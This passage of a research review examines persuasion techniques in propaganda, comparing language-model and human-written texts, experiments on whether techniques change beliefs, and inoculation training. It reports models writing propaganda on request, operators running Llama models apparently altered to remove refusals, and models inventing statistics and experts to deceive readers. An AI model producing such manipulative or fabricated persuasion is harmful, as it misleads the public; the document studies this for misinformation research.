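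The way fact-checkers select claims can also create a link between strategies in their archive. Suppose that 1,000 conspiracy claims circulate and 300 of them appeal to fear, the same 30% as among other claims. Fact-checkers review half of those 300, because they could cause harm, but only a tenth of the remaining 700. Their archive will then hold 150 conspiracy claims that appeal to fear and 70 that don't, so 68% of its conspiracy claims will appeal to fear. If they select non-conspiracy claims without regard to fear, the share of those that appeal to fear will stay at 30%.

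The archive would then show a strong link between conspiracy and fear that did not exist among the claims in circulation. The maximum-entropy baseline would not remove this link, because it takes the archive as given. Agreement across 15 languages would not rule out the problem either, since fact-checkers everywhere have reason to prioritize frightening claims. Researchers could test for it by labelling a random sample of social media posts in the same way and checking whether the same strategies appear together.

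## Persuasion techniques in machine-written and human-written texts

When researchers ask language models for propaganda, the models use more loaded language and exaggeration than human propagandists do, and some use fewer insults. The pattern depends heavily on the instructions. When models are asked for subtle persuasion, detectors find much less persuasion than in the human original. People who run propaganda sites also give models different instructions from those in the experiments, so the results may not hold for the machine-written articles that readers encounter.

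### Three models asked for propaganda

Jose and colleagues built their technique detector, the one that sometimes mistook reported insults for name-calling, to compare machine-written propaganda with human propaganda. The experiment had three steps:

1. A small version of GPT-4o summed up 1,000 news articles as thesis statements. Of these articles, 553 were propaganda and 447 were not.
2. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 wrote propaganda and neutral articles from the theses. For propaganda, the instructions asked for an extreme, one-sided and urgent article. For neutral news, they asked for balance and plain language.
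3. One classifier judged whether each article was propaganda. Six others, one for each technique, checked the articles sentence by sentence.

The technique classifiers had learned from the 2019 English news corpus, and therefore only from human writing.

The propaganda classifier recognised 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral, and 77% of those by Llama. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write such articles, so the results cover only models that comply.

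### Checking the detectors on machine-written text

A detector trained on human writing may work less well on machine-written text. AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions* describes a 2023 example in which a detector of COVID-19 misinformation missed 27 of 500 texts by GPT-3 but only two of the human-written ones.

Jose and colleagues therefore had three experts mark techniques in 200 articles by Llama 3.1. The classifier had labelled 85 of these articles as propaganda. Two experts read each article without seeing the detector's labels. The researchers then compared the number of times each technique appeared in an article, using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

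| Technique | Kappa between experts | Kappa between detector and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Name-calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

They dropped doubt from the results because the detector's agreement with one expert was barely better than chance. The detector mainly flagged questions and often missed doubt expressed as a statement. The experts also agreed less about doubt than about any other technique. The decision was sensible, but the results leave out a technique that is common in disinformation on many topics.

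The check best supports the results for loaded language. It is weaker evidence about large counts, because the researchers put all counts of four or more in one category. Llama's propaganda articles averaged 24.1 instances of persuasion techniques, or nearly five for each of the five remaining techniques, so many of the relevant counts probably fell in that category.

The experts also read only Llama's articles. A fair comparison of human-written and machine-written texts requires the detector's error rates on both, which may differ.

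### More emotive language, but not always more insults

The table compares each model's propaganda with human propaganda. "More" means a statistically significant increase for which Jose and colleagues give no multiple.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
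| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | No significant difference | About twice as much |
| Name-calling | No significant difference | About a third as much | About half as much |

These are counts per article, so longer articles would tend to have higher counts. But length alone cannot explain why the Llama and Mistral articles contained more loaded language and less name-calling.

Differences in subject might explain some of the gap in name-calling. The published examples of theses used for propaganda are mostly ordinary news items, such as Bahrain's readiness to welcome more workers from the Philippines. If the human propagandists wrote more often about political enemies, they had more targets for name-calling.

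The flag-waving result is less reliable than the one for loaded language because the detector flags phrases such as "our state" whatever the context. For example, it flagged a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake. One of the models' propaganda articles did contain clear flag-waving, describing an issue as "a matter of survival for our democracy". But a model that often writes "our" will also produce false positives. Llama and Mistral had more flag-waving labels than human journalists even in their neutral articles, which could reflect real flag-waving or this error.

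In their neutral articles, all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than human journalists did in non-propaganda articles. The same model can therefore be more or less emotive than people, depending on the request. For GPT-4o, the test statistic is the highest possible for 100 articles of each kind, which means every propaganda article it wrote contained more loaded language than every neutral one.

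### Fine-tuning changes the profile too

Jose and colleagues also tried to stop the models from writing propaganda. A standing instruction to be factual and avoid propaganda had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and the classifier still labelled 99% of its articles as propaganda.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 in three ways and then prompted each version to write propaganda on 250 new theses. Supervised fine-tuning used only neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of articles on the same thesis, one neutral and one propaganda, and trained the model to write more like the neutral one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined the two kinds of training in one step.

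| Version of Llama 3.1 | Techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

The reduction from 24.1 to 1.8 probably reflects a real change in the articles, not just success at fooling the detector. Two annotators who did not know the detector's results read 50 articles generated by the ORPO version. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were.

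Articles from the other two versions contained about the same number of techniques on average, but the DPO version had twice as many articles that the classifier labelled as propaganda. This is a reason not to use the number of techniques as a measure of propaganda.

### Five chatbots asked to strengthen human articles

Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues gave five chatbots (ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon) the full text of human-written propaganda articles and asked for more persuasive versions with the same topic, bias and style. They presented this work, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, at a Budapest workshop in November 2025.

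The 19 original articles were published between 2017 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Fact-checkers had rated them half true or mixed, and the researchers chose articles that promoted one side but had a largely true central claim. Five new versions of each article brought the collection to 114 texts.

One researcher labelled all the texts by hand with the European techniques, but did not mark anything inside direct quotations. The resulting counts therefore cover only the writer's own language, unlike counts made under the European guidelines.

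All five chatbots used more techniques on average than the human authors. Loaded language was the most common addition, and appeals to authority and to fear or prejudice also increased. Grok and DeepSeek changed the most, while Le Chat and Falcon changed the least. The machine versions averaged about 442 words and the originals 465, so length does not explain the increase.

The chatbots also used a narrower range of techniques. They tended to replace name-calling and other less frequent techniques with common ones. Jose and colleagues likewise found a lower rate of name-calling for Llama and Mistral, although the models in this study were given the human insults and could have kept them.

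These results are preliminary, and Alvestad and colleagues report the direction of the differences without counts. They had expected the chatbots to choose loaded language most often. A second annotator who did not know the source of each text would help keep that expectation from affecting the labels.

Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes early findings from the follow-up project. Machine-written propaganda again had less variety, and its appeals to authority were often generic, such as "experts believe" or "according to researchers". It also often ended with an appeal to values, for example a call for action to secure greater fairness or public trust.

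A count of appeals to authority is a poor measure of sourcing because it includes generic references. An article that attributes three claims to "experts" can get three of these labels without naming a person or study that a reader could check.

### Strong and subtle persuasion

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction but kept the subject matter the same. Their dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 machine-written texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian.

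For English, they started with 1,500 human texts that annotators had classed as persuasive. A third came from news articles, a third from posts by diplomats and government bodies on X, and a third from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds. The other languages used news only. Four models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each produced four versions of every text:

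- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion
- a version with subtler persuasion
- a version with stronger persuasion
- a freely written persuasive text based on a short factual summary of the original

The same four models then served as detectors, judging whether each text was persuasive but not naming techniques. The average changes below cover all the English texts, and the right-hand column gives one detector's results for news.

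| Text | Average change in F1 from the human originals | F1 of GPT-4.1 Mini on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | | 0.740 |
| Paraphrase | −0.67% | 0.701 |
| Subtler version | −20.42% | 0.403 |
| Stronger version | +5.33% | 0.815 |
| Freely written text | +9.75% | 0.896 |

The percentages are averages relative to the original F1, and individual results vary widely. Subtler versions lowered F1 by 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini on news but only 5% for Gemma on Reddit comments. The pattern was similar in the other five languages, where subtler versions lowered F1 by 9% to 43%.

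The paraphrases are a useful control for machine style. In these tests, the persuasive texts were machine-written and the non-persuasive ones were human-written. A detector that reacted to machine style would therefore have scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, but the score hardly changed. The higher scores on the stronger and freely written versions probably come from more obvious persuasion.

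It is harder to know whether the subtler versions were still persuasive. Two trained annotators checked 400 English texts from the dataset, and both accepted 97.69% of them on the persuasion criteria. The models therefore probably did not remove all persuasion from most of the subtler texts. But the published figure covers all the checked texts together, so the rate for the subtler ones could be somewhat lower.

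### Stylistic differences

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared the machine-written English texts with the human originals on 196 linguistic features. The clearest difference was in vocabulary. The machine-written texts had more distinct content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives), less repetition of words, and fewer function words (such as articles and prepositions). They also tended to have more commas and dashes, and fewer sentences with inverted word order.

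The researchers measured each difference with a paired Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between a text and its original by the standard deviation of those differences. For distinct content words, d was between 0.76 and 0.90 in the paraphrases and reached 1.41 in GPT-4.1 Mini's freely written texts. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 1.41 would mean that about 92% of those texts had a higher value than their originals.

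Length cannot explain the difference in the share of distinct words between the paraphrases and the human texts. Shorter texts tend to have a higher share because they leave less room for repetition, but the paraphrases were longer on average, at 79 words compared with 72.

Other features changed with the instruction. The stronger versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst". The subtler ones used "might" more often and contained more plain statements, with fewer exclamations and rhetorical questions. The freely written texts used more imperatives, which would tend to produce more labels from the "call" group.

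The researchers compared only persuasive texts, so these features do not show that models persuade differently from people. Models may use a more varied vocabulary in every kind of writing.

### How subtle persuasion lowers the counts

Subtle persuasion can lower technique counts because the technique is no longer there, or because the detector misses it. Take two invented sentences:

> The vandals on the council are butchering our park.

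> Some families might wonder whether the council has fully considered what the park means to them.

The first contains name-calling ("vandals") and loaded language ("butchering"), while the second contains neither. The second still casts doubt on the council, but a detector that mainly recognises doubt in questions could easily miss it. A count limited to the five techniques in the propaganda experiment would record no persuasion in the second.

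The Persuaficial scores give an idea of how large the detection problem can be. In each English test, half the texts were persuasive and half were not, so F1 depends on two rates:

F1 = 2 × detection rate / (1 + detection rate + false-alarm rate)

The researchers generated versions of only the persuasive texts, so the non-persuasive texts were the same in every test and a detector's false-alarm rate should not have changed. Whatever that rate was, the scores imply that GPT-4.1 Mini recognised about 57% fewer of the subtler news texts than of the human originals, a larger drop than the 46% fall in F1.

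Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate was 15%, which is compatible with the published scores, and that a researcher uses it on five collections of news texts. Suppose 60% of the texts in each collection are persuasive.

| Collection | Detection rate | Share the detector would call persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Subtler machine versions | 29% | 23% |
| Machine paraphrases | 62% | 43% |
| Human originals | 68% | 47% |
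| Stronger machine versions | 79% | 53% |
| Freely written machine texts | 93% | 62% |

The researcher could conclude that machine-written news is half as persuasive as human news, or a third more persuasive, when the true share is the same in both. Correcting the figures would require a hand-labelled sample from each machine-written collection, because the detector's error rates for human texts do not apply to machine-written ones.

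### When the instruction names the technique

In some datasets, the instructions alone determine how often each technique appears. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from US defence and research agencies. For each release, each model wrote one statement and one social media post using each of the 23 European techniques, for a total of 134,136 texts.

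Each technique is therefore assigned to exactly 5,832 texts. The straw man is as common as loaded language by design, unlike in the European news dataset. Such a collection can help train a detector for rare techniques, but its frequencies are no evidence of which techniques the models would use if none were assigned.

Poungpeth and colleagues studied ordinary conversations in which nobody asked the model to persuade. They found at least one of their 40 techniques in 99.96% of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human ones. The chatbots' most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of their conversations and 22.6% of the human replies. People appealed to negative emotions more often and used more personal testimony from non-experts than the chatbots did.

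The gap in logical appeals is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because a conversation can contain several replies, any of which could include one. Even so, the chatbots' preference for logical appeals is very different from the fear and loaded language in GPT-4o's propaganda. The two studies used different lists of techniques and different models, but the comparison is further reason to expect the mix of techniques a model uses to depend on its task.

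### What operators publish

The people who run propaganda sites may not ask language models for "propaganda". Some of their instructions are known because parts of them accidentally appeared in published articles that the models wrote.

*Propaganda Forensics* examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. A language model found traces of the generation process in 238 articles, on 50 of the sites. The traces included comments on the task, stray English, and claims to be an expert with decades of experience. The model's counts are approximate because nobody checked them against a hand-labelled sample.

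One article included the model's ten-point checklist of how it had followed its instructions. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article, leave out references to other media, criticise the French and Ukrainian leadership, and present Vladimir Putin favourably. The checklist includes political targets but no persuasion techniques.

Overall, the articles fit these instructions fairly well. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in human-written articles from the Ouest-France press group. They were also more subjective and more negative than the human-written articles, and according to one of the sentiment models, they became more negative towards the end. One article claimed that Emmanuel Macron's government had worsened a critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles, a claim that combines exaggeration with an appeal to fear.

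This comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the two collections also differ in purpose. Human propagandists might have quoted just as few people and criticised Macron just as often. The checklist is better evidence because it links particular features to instructions, but it comes from a single article.

Refusals and protective fine-tuning may have little effect on such operators. The Insikt Group, which investigated the campaign, attributes the articles to Llama 3 models that the operators ran themselves, probably including versions altered to remove refusals. *Propaganda Forensics* tested this attribution by having seven models rewrite the articles, since a model tends to change machine-written text less than human text. The results were consistent with Llama 3, but a Mistral model produced the strongest signal.

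A site that switched to AI offers a closer comparison. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles with minimal changes, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Notes left in some of the rewritten articles show that the model had instructions to favour Republicans or be cynical about the US government and NATO.

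After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its more active earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, with more on crime, guns and international news. A survey experiment found that the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

Wack and colleagues did not count persuasion techniques. A simple before-and-after count would be hard to interpret because the site changed its sources and subjects along with its method, and technique use varies with the subject. A count per article would also not reflect the growth in output. Even if rewriting had halved the number of techniques in each article, the total number of techniques published per day would have risen by 20%.

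*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often AI agents write propaganda when their operators have many different aims. It examined 673,127 posts from Moltbook, a social network where people register and instruct agents, which then post by themselves. GPT-4o mini labelled 6.3% of the posts as propaganda and 1.0% as political propaganda. Its propaganda labels agreed moderately well with those of two experts (kappa 0.64 and 0.67).

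The 6.3% is far below the 77% to 99% for models that researchers had asked to write propaganda, although the texts and detectors also differ. It is also an imperfect measure of what agents do unprompted, because their owners' instructions are mostly unknown and some posts may come from people pretending to be agents. Ten of the 93,714 agents produced 24% of the political propaganda, so the techniques in those posts could largely reflect the instructions of ten or fewer people.

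## Whether the techniques change what readers believe

Name-calling and loaded language are common in misleading content, but in an experiment on more than 5,000 Europeans they made people slightly less likely to agree with a claim, whether true or false. Techniques that seem to supply evidence, such as appeals to authority and invented statistics, have been more persuasive.

A technique may be common because it persuades readers, because it is easy to write, or because it pleases readers who already agree. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting techniques. They have to randomly assign people to see the same claim with or without the technique.

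Real conversations are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Petrova and colleagues found that 72% of the donation conversations in which the persuader offered something in return ended in a donation, compared with 52% of the others. But their example of such an offer begins "That's great! Every bit helps", so the listener had apparently already agreed to give, and that willingness may have prompted the offer. The strategies were also weak predictors of donations overall. Given one conversation that led to a donation and one that did not, a model using only the categories of strategy in each would correctly tell which was which 58% of the time.

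### True and false claims about climate change

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. The experiment tested seven techniques that a classifier had detected in climate coverage from both mainstream and misinforming outlets.

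The researchers wrote a true and a false claim on each of eight topics. For wildfires, for example, the true claim was that global warming worsens them by drying out vegetation and soil, and the false claim was that government policies are their main cause. Each participant read four true and four false statements. Five of the eight used a technique, such as "It's that simple" (a conversation killer) or "It is foolish to…" (loaded language). Participants rated their agreement with each claim on a six-point scale and later rated how convincing each statement was.

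The table shows how many points each technique added or removed, compared with statements that used none.

| Technique | Agreement, true claims | Agreement, false claims | Persuasiveness, true claims | Persuasiveness, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | −0.07 | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.12 |
| False dilemma | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Appeal to popularity | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
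| Casting doubt | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Loaded language | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Conversation killer | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| Name-calling | −0.35 | −0.17 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| All seven together | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Across true and false claims combined, the techniques lowered agreement by 0.10 points (0.06 standard deviations) and perceived persuasiveness by 0.13 points (0.09 standard deviations). Both effects are very small. The drop in agreement came mainly from the true claims. For false claims, the average effect on agreement was −0.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

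Only the appeal to authority and the false dilemma increased agreement with false claims. Name-calling, conversation killers and loaded language reduced it.

All these effects are small compared with the effect of whether a claim is true. Without any technique, participants agreed with true claims 1.27 points more than with false ones. An appeal to authority narrowed that gap to 1.03 points, mostly by raising agreement with false claims. Name-calling narrowed it to 1.09 points by lowering agreement with true claims about twice as much as with false ones, which shows that a technique can narrow the gap without increasing belief in false claims.

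The appeal to authority may have worked on false claims because of its wording. One version told participants that "renowned climate scientists" were confident in the claim. This added little to a true claim, since most participants would have assumed it, but it gave them new and untrue information about the evidence for a false one. Guo and colleagues label this separately, as false attribution. The most effective technique in the experiment thus changed the supposed facts as well as the style. But one version of the appeal to popularity also claimed that most scientists agreed, and that technique had no clear effect on false claims, so invented expert support does not always help.

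The stimuli were also somewhat artificial. Statements with a technique averaged 65 words, compared with 42 for plain ones, and participants found them harder to understand. The negative effect remained after Bruns and colleagues controlled for the difficulty ratings, but a practised propagandist would probably fit an insult into a text more smoothly than the study's standard phrases did.

The sample is a more serious limitation. *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a 2025 Joint Research Centre brief on the same experiment, reports that 92% of participants agreed that climate change is occurring and 82% that humans cause it. In a false statement, a phrase such as "only wannabe-experts disregard that…" insults the scientists whom most of these participants believed. The experiment therefore mainly measured how such insults affect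 people who agree with the scientists being insulted, and climate sceptics might react differently.

Bruns and colleagues report that the techniques had more effect on people with strong views in either direction, but their measure can produce this pattern even if the techniques have no effect. For each person, they compared average agreement with the five statements that used a technique and the three that did not. Neither group can be half true and half false, so the averages can differ because one group has a larger share of true statements. Suppose two of the three plain statements and two of the five others are true, and someone rates every true claim 6 and every false claim 1, whatever the wording. The plain statements then average 4.33 and the others 3.00, an apparent effect of 1.33 points. A moderate who rates true claims 4 and false ones 3 would show an apparent effect of only 0.27.

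Another experiment, *Testing the impact of fallacies and contrarian claims in climate change misinformation*, used 30 invented Facebook posts that varied both the claim and the faulty reasoning. The claim made a substantial difference to how credible a post seemed, but the type of fallacy did not. Attacks on climate solutions seemed the most credible. Each combination of claim and fallacy appeared in only one post, so quirks of wording could have hidden a small effect of the fallacies.

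### Eight deceptive strategies

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied longer arguments, in which the evidence itself could be false. They first collected 3,360 arguments from 20 language models that were allowed to deceive. Two people and three models described the main deceptive pattern in each argument, and no model described arguments from its own family. Experts filtered and merged the resulting 79 candidate strategies into eight.

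The researchers then randomly assigned 602 participants to ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read arguments that each used one strategy, and a ninth read arguments that combined three. The control group read arguments based only on facts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the arguments, at 250 to 300 words each.

Every participant read ten arguments on topics such as lab-grown meat and drone registration. Five supported the participant's existing view and five opposed it. An argument counted as successful if the participant's rating moved at all in its direction on a seven-point scale.

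| Strategy | How it deceives | Success rate when supporting → opposing the reader's view | Significantly more opinion change than genuine facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects them misleadingly | 35.2% → 69.7% | Yes, when opposing |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges others to disprove it | 28.2% → 57.3% | Yes, when opposing |
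| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context | 27.0% → 39.7% | No |
| Topic manipulation | Distorts the opposing case or changes the subject | 27.3% → 39.0% | No |
| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises do not support | No significant difference | No |
| Emotional manipulation | Replaces reasons with pity, hope or fear | No significant difference | No |
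| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | No significant difference | No |
| Manipulative framing | Steers judgement with slanted words and metaphors | No significant difference | No |

Yeo and colleagues emphasise that deception worked best when it argued against a reader's existing view. The success rates exaggerate this, because a person who already agrees completely cannot agree more, and people who rate a topic twice tend to move from the ends of the scale towards the middle. That movement counts as a success for an opposing argument and a failure for a supporting one. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, and only two strategies showed an effect in that comparison.

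Emotional manipulation and manipulative framing, the two strategies closest to loaded language, did not pass it. The experiment had about 60 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. The combined arguments, which mixed these two strategies with information manipulation, did no better than the best single strategy.

Authority misuse was also no more convincing than the control, although the appeal to authority had worked on false climate claims. This is probably because the control in the climate experiment was a short plain statement, while here it was a full argument with real research findings. An invented expert may be more convincing than no evidence but no more convincing than good evidence.

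One possible reason invented facts persuade better than real ones is that a writer can make up exactly the figure the argument needs, such as a share of imported medicines that are counterfeit. Real figures are often less striking and come with qualifications. This explanation does not cover uncertainty exploitation, which works without evidence. Participants who knew more about a topic changed their beliefs less under both strategies, and the decline was steeper for uncertainty exploitation.

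Interviews with ten further participants suggest that readers who notice a false number may still be influenced by it, though ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. One participant thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the situation it described possible. Another doubted the figures in an argument about banning petrol cars, yet moved from strong opposition to neutrality.

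The topics may have made persuasion easier than usual, because Yeo and colleagues chose the ten on which the most people started out neutral. The results are therefore weak evidence about persuasion on subjects such as immigration or abortion, on which many readers have firm views. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after participants finished reading.

### The number of facts and their accuracy

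Other experiments have tested machine-written persuasion as a whole. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured how far American respondents agreed with the theses of articles written by foreign propagandists and by GPT-3. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and could match the originals when a person edited the instructions, selected the best output, or did both. Wack and colleagues found DC Weekly's articles about as persuasive after its switch to AI as before. They compared only articles about the war in Ukraine, to reduce differences in topic.

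Neither experiment isolates the effect of a technique, because the articles differ in their facts and arguments as well as their wording. The results give some reason to doubt that more emotive language is more persuasive. Later models use more loaded language in their propaganda than human propagandists do, but in these two experiments the machine-written articles were at best roughly as persuasive as the human-written ones. This comparison is loose because nobody counted the techniques in the articles respondents read.

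In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) studied invented statistics in debates between people and GPT-4o mini. The most effective version combined these statistics with arguments tailored to the person's background and personality. It had a 51% chance of moving someone's opinion in its direction, compared with 32% for a short text by a human. But only 33 people took part. If the two figures came from separate groups of that size, the true difference could be anywhere from about −4 to 42 percentage points. Unlike the human text, the most effective version was also interactive and personalised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the invented statistics.

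Much stronger evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions on how to persuade. These included storytelling, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's moral values) and providing facts and evidence. The basic version asked the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

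The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic version, as did deep canvassing, a method campaigners developed for long, personal conversations with voters. Instructions that led to more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

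When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims and may not have added to the persuasion. In one test of this, Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show much about the effect of falsehood.

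Better evidence on that point comes from a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the other party had lied (a correlation of 0.05), so listeners seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones.

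Style mattered less in these conversations. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. The models were more persuasive than the human persuaders even though they used fewer intensifying words.

These experiments do not prove that adding claims makes a message more persuasive, because the researchers never varied the number of claims alone. When they limited a model to human speed and message length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, but its messages also became much shorter and came much more slowly.

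The results come from conversations, but most research on technique frequency covers articles and posts. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A reader who can ask questions may get more out of a long series of facts than someone skimming an article.

The number of apparent facts may also matter in articles, but the usual technique counts don't measure it. The European list has no label for misleading statistics, so an article could contain 30 false figures in neutral language and receive no labels.

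### Why emotive wording can be common but weak

A writer may want attention more than agreement. Bruns and colleagues cite research in which negative language and references to group identity increased clicks on online news. Extra clicks can make up for an article being less persuasive. Suppose an article with a plain headline gets 1,000 readers and persuades 5% of them, or 50 people. If an angrier version gets 2,000 readers and persuades only 4%, it persuades 80 people. The owner of a site funded by advertising would prefer the second version even if it persuaded nobody.

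Emotive wording may also work mainly on people who already agree. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025) describes research by Kreps and Kriner (2022) in which people found emotionally charged misinformation credible when it supported their beliefs, but not when it contradicted them. Such readers can't agree much more than they already do, so an experiment measuring changes of opinion could easily record no effect.

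Readers may still become more willing to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In their second study, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Arousing emotion raised it more, and letting the model combine all the approaches raised it most, by 23.7 points.

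Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. An insult that puts off undecided people could therefore help a campaign that needs its supporters to sign, donate or turn up. However, the petition experiment did not test insults, and its eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues go further and conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are unrelated. Their first study found a correlation of 0.05 between the two, but it covered only 15 experimental conditions, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

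Some emotional techniques do change attitudes. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* also summarises a 2015 analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues of 127 studies of fear appeals, with 27,372 participants. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of those who did not. Fear appeals worked better when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. The climate experiment did not test appeals to fear, so its results for loaded language and name-calling may not apply to other emotive techniques.

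The simplest explanation for the frequency of loaded language is that it takes only one word. An angry writer may call a plan "savage" without thinking about strategy, while a convincing false statistic has to be made up. None of these experiments tested this explanation. Testing it would require studying writers instead of readers.

Neither the climate experiment nor the one on deceptive strategies measured sharing, or the effect of seeing the same insult every day for months. The effect of a single exposure tends to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repetition might sustain a weak effect or make readers tire of the technique.

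## Whether learning the techniques helps people and models judge claims

Learning about persuasion techniques seems to make people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, mainly when they know little about the subject. Language models have improved more in tests, although much of their gain may come from having to analyse a text before judging it. Knowing the techniques helps little when a false claim is stated plainly.

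### Inoculation and the dispute over it

Most training of this kind draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. The theory holds that people who see a weakened form of a misleading argument should resist the full version later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes inoculation as warning people that someone may try to mislead them and giving them a refutation in advance. Inoculation can be issue-based, which refutes a particular false claim, or technique-based, which teaches people to recognise devices such as emotional manipulation in the hope that they will notice them in claims nobody has checked yet.

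The best-known technique-based inoculations are online games. *Bad News* teaches six techniques and *Go Viral!*, which is about COVID-19, teaches three. In most trials, players rated false headlines as less believable after the game. They may have learned to recognise false headlines, or they may just have become more suspicious of all headlines. Suppose a reader judges 100 false headlines and 100 true ones:

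| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 |
| After training, if only suspicion grows | 75 | 34 |
| After training, if discrimination improves | 75 | 20 |

A study that counted only the false headlines would report the same success in both cases. Signal detection theory distinguishes them. In its standard model, the reader in the second row is no better than before at telling true headlines from false ones, but needs less doubt to reject a headline.

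Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five earlier studies of two inoculation games. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a random true item as more believable than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, but both made players more inclined to call any item false.

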